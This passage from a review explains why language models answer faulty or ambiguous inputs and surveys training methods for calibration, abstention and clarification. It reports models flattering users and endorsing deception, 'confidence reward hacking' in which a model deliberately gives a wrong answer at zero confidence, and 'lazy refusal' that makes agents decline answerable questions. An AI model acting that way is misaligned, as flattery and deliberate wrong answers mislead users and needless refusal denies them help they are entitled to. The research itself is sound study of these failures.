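The problem extended beyond one update. Cheng (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, talking to a flattering model made people less willing to repair the relationship. But participants rated the flattering replies as better and trusted the model more, so training on those ratings would have made the flattery worse.

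The same pressure may well encourage models to accept the premise of a nonsensical question, since this is also a way of agreeing with the user. But Cheng's participants asked for personal advice, and their questions made sense. The most direct evidence on abstention suggests the opposite effect. In *AbstentionBench*'s test of Tülu 3, the stage of training on human preferences made the model abstain more in most scenarios, and the 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues cites studies in which such training reduced false statements. Raters can favour "I don't know" if they have time to check the facts or are told to value candour, and they favour invented answers mainly when they judge a reply by how it reads.

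Once a model is in use, users probably also under-report misreadings. They can complain about an invented reference if they spot it, but they may never notice that a sensible answer addresses a slightly different question from the one they asked. The developer then gets no complaint to learn from.

### How much each cause explains

Next-token prediction explains the least about why a model answers when it should ask. A model that must always produce a next token can still produce "Could you attach the file again?" Claude 3.5 Haiku's circuit for unknown names even makes an apology the default response. The inequality from Kalai and colleagues applies to any model fitted to the distribution of its training text, whether or not it works word by word.

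Pretraining explains why the wrong answer reads so well, since it trains models to produce fluent text. The choice of training text probably matters too. People who can't make sense of an article seldom publish a reply to say so, and questions about images normally come with their images. The training data will therefore contain few examples of readers saying they haven't understood.

Gu and colleagues' study of incomplete questions gives a rough estimate of how much rewards for answering can explain. In 33% of the cases where DeepSeek's model failed to abstain, it had already written that something was missing. The share was 40% for Qwen's model. Rewards for answering explain these failures well, because a short instruction to report gaps corrected most of them.

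In the other 60% to 67% of failures, the models' output never mentioned a gap. Rewards may explain some of these failures too, because the same instruction led the models to detect more gaps, which shows they could detect more than they had been. But they still missed many, and a better scoring rule would not by itself enable them to detect those. These figures come from two open models of modest size, and the proportions may differ in stronger models.

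Among the rewards that may lead models to answer when they should abstain, the evidence is strongest for training on problems that always have answers, because when Song, Shi and Zhao changed the mix of problems, the behaviour changed too. Benchmark scoring probably encourages this kind of training, since developers have good reason to train on problems like those in benchmarks, but nobody has measured how much. The evidence is weakest for human preferences, which sometimes discourage such failures to abstain. They may matter more in areas such as health advice, where software can't check the final answer and a model's reward depends largely on how people rate the reply.

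## Training and system design that make the signal more reliable

If a model's rewards lead it to answer inputs it hasn't understood, developers can change the rewards. OpenAI and Anthropic already say they want better behaviour. In its summary of the work by Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI cites its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, under which a model should express uncertainty or ask for clarification rather than give confident information that may be wrong. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to be calibrated and open about its confidence, and to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Neither company sets a target for how many faulty inputs a model should catch or how many sound questions it may turn away. With most of the methods researchers have tried, models catch more faulty inputs but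 also turn away more sound questions.

### Rewards for accurate confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning pays as much for a lucky guess as for a well-founded answer. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that it raised a small model's average confidence on competition mathematics from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence, q, after each answer and changed the reward to

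reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure in forecasting. A right answer at 80% confidence earns 1 − 0.04 = 0.96, and a wrong one earns −0.64. If the model is right 60% of the time on such questions, it averages 0.32. It would average 0.36 by stating 60%, and no other figure does better.

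A model with a probability p of being right scores best by stating p as its confidence. Its average score is then p², so it also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. But replacing the squared penalty with a logarithmic one can reward a deliberately wrong answer. A model with a 60% chance of being right would then average about −0.07 at best with its most likely answer, but could get 0 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) calls this "confidence reward hacking" and shows that it can happen on practical datasets.

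Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights on 20,000 questions whose answers depend on combining two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked information it needed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six unfamiliar sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense:

| | Before training | Rewarded for correctness only | Rewarded for correctness and calibration |
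|---|---|---|---|
| **Familiar questions** | | | |
| Accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| **Unfamiliar questions** | | | |
| Accuracy | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The new reward hardly affected accuracy, and the model had to answer every question. On unfamiliar questions, its calibration error was seven times as large as on familiar ones, with its stated confidence off by about 21 percentage points on average. Its AUROC was almost the same, meaning that its confidence still ranked right answers above wrong ones about as well. The calibration error is therefore more of a problem for a user who reads "80%" than for a developer who only needs a cut-off. In a version trained on mathematics, first training the model on example analyses of uncertainty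 improved calibration further, but accuracy on unfamiliar tasks fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

A model can also become better calibrated by learning how often it fails overall. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes training an agent whose individual steps succeeded only 5.7% of the time. Its average confidence fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%, which greatly reduced its calibration error, but its AUROC rose by only 0.05 to 0.10. An agent that stated 5.7% at every step would be perfectly calibrated but, like System A in the earlier example, would not help identify the failures. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a supervised warm-up intended to improve calibration lowered AUROC on unfamiliar tasks from 0.66 to 0.61.

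Stated percentages are also hard to train. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that even after calibration training, they cluster on the same few values for right and wrong answers. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model with a reward like Damani and colleagues'. The model's average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93, while its accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. These runs were lightly tuned, so they don't show that the method fails in general. Training the model to state what a probe read from its activations worked much better, with a calibration error of 0.03 on familiar questions. This suggests that the model already had a usable signal and needed to learn how to report it.

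### Rewards for declining to answer

A model can also learn to abstain if training rewards "I don't know" more than a wrong answer and less than a right one. The usual training method compares several attempts at the same question. *TruthRL* (2025) explains that a right-or-wrong reward gives an abstention and a wrong answer the same score, so the model doesn't learn to prefer abstaining. A three-way reward scores the abstention higher, which makes it more likely.

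The middle reward, given for abstaining, is hard to set. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested several values on medical exam questions. One small model never abstained when it lost half a point for doing so, and always abstained when it earned 0.3 points. Another model, Qwen-3-4B, abstained on 41% of questions at 0.3 points, and its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3% of all questions. It answered about 49% correctly, compared with at most 67.5% before, so it may have given up 19 right answers per hundred questions to avoid 22 wrong ones.

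Models trained this way often end up always abstaining. Early in training, most attempts at hard questions are wrong, so abstaining nearly always looks better than trying. Once the model abstains on every attempt, it has no differences between attempts to learn from. *KARL* (2026) calls this the "abstention trap". Agents that search for information may also fall into it because refusing is much easier than completing a multi-step search. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) counters this "lazy refusal" by lowering the reward for refusing whenever the agent refuses too often.

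Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, changed the quantity that training maximises instead:

(1 − c) × log(probability of a right answer) + c × log(1 − probability of a wrong answer)

Here c sets how cautious the model should be. The logarithm of a number close to zero is very large and negative, so a model that never answers correctly scores badly even if it gives no wrong answers. The model therefore still has an incentive to solve problems when it abstains almost every time.

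They trained a model with 4 billion weights on mathematics problems, adding one of five instructions to each problem. The instructions ranged from always attempting an answer to avoiding guesses, and each had its own value of c. On AIME, a difficult school competition, switching from the boldest instruction to the most cautious cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered the share of problems solved by 3.1 percentage points. This is a good tradeoff, but the model had solved at most 21% of the problems under the boldest instruction, so it lost about a seventh of its right answers. Under the most cautious instruction, it also declined to answer roughly three quarters of the problems.

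### Setting the required accuracy in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues' proposal to state the penalty for a wrong answer in each question works only if a model answers less often when the penalty is higher. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a model on randomly chosen confidence thresholds with matching penalties. The model refused equally often at every threshold, and refused too often even when wrong answers carried no penalty.

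*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces this failure to the way training scores each attempt, by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose half of the attempts at a question abstain and half are wrong. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a target of 50% and 9 points at a target of 90%. After the division, each abstention counts as +1 and each wrong answer as −1 in both cases, so the model gets almost no indication that the target in the prompt matters.

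He and colleagues removed the division. They also gradually scaled down the rewards at high targets during training, because the large penalties would otherwise have outweighed everything else. When they raised the target from 10% to 90%, the model abstained on about 49% of questions instead of 19%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. One model could now adjust its caution on request, although its accuracy still fell well short of the 90% target. Per hundred questions, the higher target meant roughly 16 fewer wrong answers and 14 fewer right ones, which is worthwhile for questions about drug doses but probably not for questions about films.

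### Wording that matches internal uncertainty

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained models to attach a confidence score to each sentence in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*. They rewarded scores that matched the model's internal confidence, which they estimated from how consistently the model gave the same answer when sampled repeatedly. The model also had to predict how well its scores would match, and accurate predictions increased the reward for a good match. A second model then turned the scores into phrases such as "probably", adapted to the reader.

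Researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on 2,000 trivia questions and tested them on ten datasets, including mathematics and science. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Llama rose from 0.60 to 0.84 and Qwen from 0.54 to 0.83. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.70 and GPT-5 reached 0.61, even with prompts designed to help them. Without the self-prediction, Qwen scored only 0.51. The training did not reduce accuracy, and human judges strongly preferred the hedged wording to that of an earlier method.

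This is good evidence that honest wording can carry over to new subjects. But the training target is the model's internal confidence rather than the truth, so a perfectly faithful model that consistently misread an input would still state its misreading without hedging.

### Rewarding a useful question

When a query leaves out a detail, asking for it helps more than hedging. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models often recognise an ambiguous query but answer as if it were clear. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) used queries about financial tables to train a 7-billion-parameter model to ask for clarification. A typical query asks for a company's operating loss carryforward without specifying a year, when the table lists figures for both 2018 and 2019.

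One of their rewards measures how much the user's reply helps:

usefulness = log P(right answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(right answer | conversation without it)

A fixed copy of the model calculates the probability of the right answer before and after the user's reply. If the reply raises it from 20% to 60%, the question's usefulness is log 3, or about 1.1. "Which period are you asking about?" scores well because the reply settles which figure is right. "Could you provide more context?" scores poorly because the user tends to repeat the original question.

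This reward can't teach a model that never asks anything, so Li and colleagues added a second one. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous query, and loses 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear one. They also ran versions without one or both rewards:

| | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Answer score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, told it may ask | 33% | 41% | 0.48 |
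| Both rewards | 87% | 26% | 0.80 |
| Without the usefulness reward | 76% | 17% | 0.74 |
| Without the ambiguity reward | 17% | 4% | 0.74 |
| With neither | 9% | 4% | 0.68 |

The untrained model asked more often about clear queries than about ambiguous ones, so letting it ask was of little use without training. The trained model had a false-alarm rate of 26%, and only about 16% of the queries in this benchmark are ambiguous, so around six in ten of its clarifying questions would concern clear queries. Answers still improved overall, but a user might find the unnecessary questions tiresome. GPT-4o simulated the user, and its replies always reflected a definite intent and never showed impatience.

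It isn't clear whether a model trained to ask for clarification will also do so when it meets new kinds of ambiguity. Li and colleagues report that their method "transfers" to conversations about passages of text and to open questions, but they retrained the model on each dataset, using labels for what was ambiguous. On two sets of ordinary trivia questions that were not in its training data, the model asked for clarification on 5.6% and 9.4% of the questions, so it had not learned to ask all the time. But without labels for which of those questions were ambiguous, we can't tell whether it asked about the right ones.

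### Checks outside the model's own report

Instead of relying on what a model says about itself, a developer can compare several of its answers. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed the best-known version, semantic entropy, in 2023. Farquhar and colleagues developed it further in 2024, in the work that defined confabulations as arbitrary wrong answers. The software asks the same question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and calculates

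semantic entropy = −Σ p × log p

where p is the share of answers in each group. Grouping by meaning stops "Paris" and "It's Paris" from counting as a disagreement. If ten answers split evenly between two meanings, the entropy is 0.69. If all ten agree, it is 0.

A semantic entropy of 0 shows that a model's interpretation is stable, but the interpretation can still be wrong. If a model answers the altered cowboy riddle with the horse's name ten times out of ten, its entropy is 0, just as it would be if the model had understood the riddle. The same is true if a problem omits a price and the model fills in the same plausible one every time. Asking a different model helps only if that model makes different mistakes. Looking for a trick caused 90.8% of the errors that nine models made on the altered riddles, so a second model might well repeat the misreading.

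Agreement between attempts is more useful when the misreading varies from one attempt to the next, as can happen with blurred or cluttered text in an image. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) compared agreement with trained detectors on this kind of error. On new datasets, the best probe averaged 0.636 at deciding correctly whether to abstain, and agreement scored higher. A probe trained on the broadest dataset reached 0.675, narrowly beating agreement, but agreement needs no training examples.

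Ordinary software can detect a missing input before the model runs, without any need to judge the model's answer. It can check that an upload finished, that an image file opens, that a PDF yielded some text, and that a long document fitted within the token limit. If a check fails, the software can stop and tell the user, or add a statement to the model's input that the file is missing. That statement should report what the software opened, not just what the user meant to send, because a line mentioning an attachment misled the models in *MIRAGE*.

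Such checks refuse very few good questions. Their main false alarms would come from messages that mention an attachment but include the relevant text in the message itself. They can't detect that a user uploaded the wrong scan or that a legible document leaves out a dose, so catching those faults still depends on the model.

### Faults unlike those in training

A model trained to express doubt about a certain kind of question may have learned to detect when it can't answer, or it may have learned only to recognize such questions and respond with doubtful wording. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by testing the model on kinds of faulty input that its training didn't include.

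Probes have had mixed results on kinds of questions they were not trained on. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's reasoning would end in a wrong answer. Probes trained on school mathematics worked nearly as well on olympiad problems, and those trained on olympiad problems worked only slightly less well on school mathematics. These problems differ in difficulty but not in subject. *You Only Pass Once* (2026) tested whether abstention carries over between more varied tasks. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, one version caught only 8% of the questions that lacked sufficient information in a new dataset, and another declined 91% and 70% of the answerable questions in two new datasets. In a model with 7 billion weights, the training did carry over, but the result (0.682) was no better than giving the unmodified model an option to abstain (0.702).

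In the broadest test, Arora and colleagues gave the model they had trained to abstain only on mathematics 8,220 questions from *AbstentionBench*, which covers many subjects and kinds of fault. They measured F1, which combines the share of abstentions that were justified with the share of unanswerable questions that the model abstained on. The model scored 0.472 with a fairly bold instruction and 0.677 with the most cautious one, compared with 0.590 for an ordinary chat model of the same size.

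Arora and colleagues call this a hint of generalisation, which seems about right. In their sample, 44.7% of the questions were unanswerable. A model that abstained on every question would catch all of them and be right to abstain 44.7% of the time, giving an F1 of 2 × 0.447 ÷ 1.447, or about 0.62. The cautious model scored only a little higher than this and the ordinary model scored lower, though the comparison is approximate because the published scores are averages across datasets. Some of the rise from 0.472 to 0.677 may therefore come from abstaining more often in general, rather than from recognising faulty questions better.

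The model's reasoning also raises doubt about what it learned. When it gave up on mathematics problems, it cited the time it had already spent or advanced techniques it could not recall. In one case it cited the "time allowed", although the problem set no time limit. Sometimes it had a better reason, such as noticing that its equations required a fraction where only a whole number was possible. All of these remarks concern the difficulty of a problem, and none would help a user who had left out a fact.

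*AbstentionBench* used software that counted the fixed reply "I don't know" as an abstention, whatever the model's reason for giving it. A model could therefore earn full credit on the question about a dog's prednisone dose because it was unsure about veterinary medicine, without noticing that the dog's weight was missing. A stricter test would require the model to ask for the weight, and to give the dose when an almost identical question includes it.
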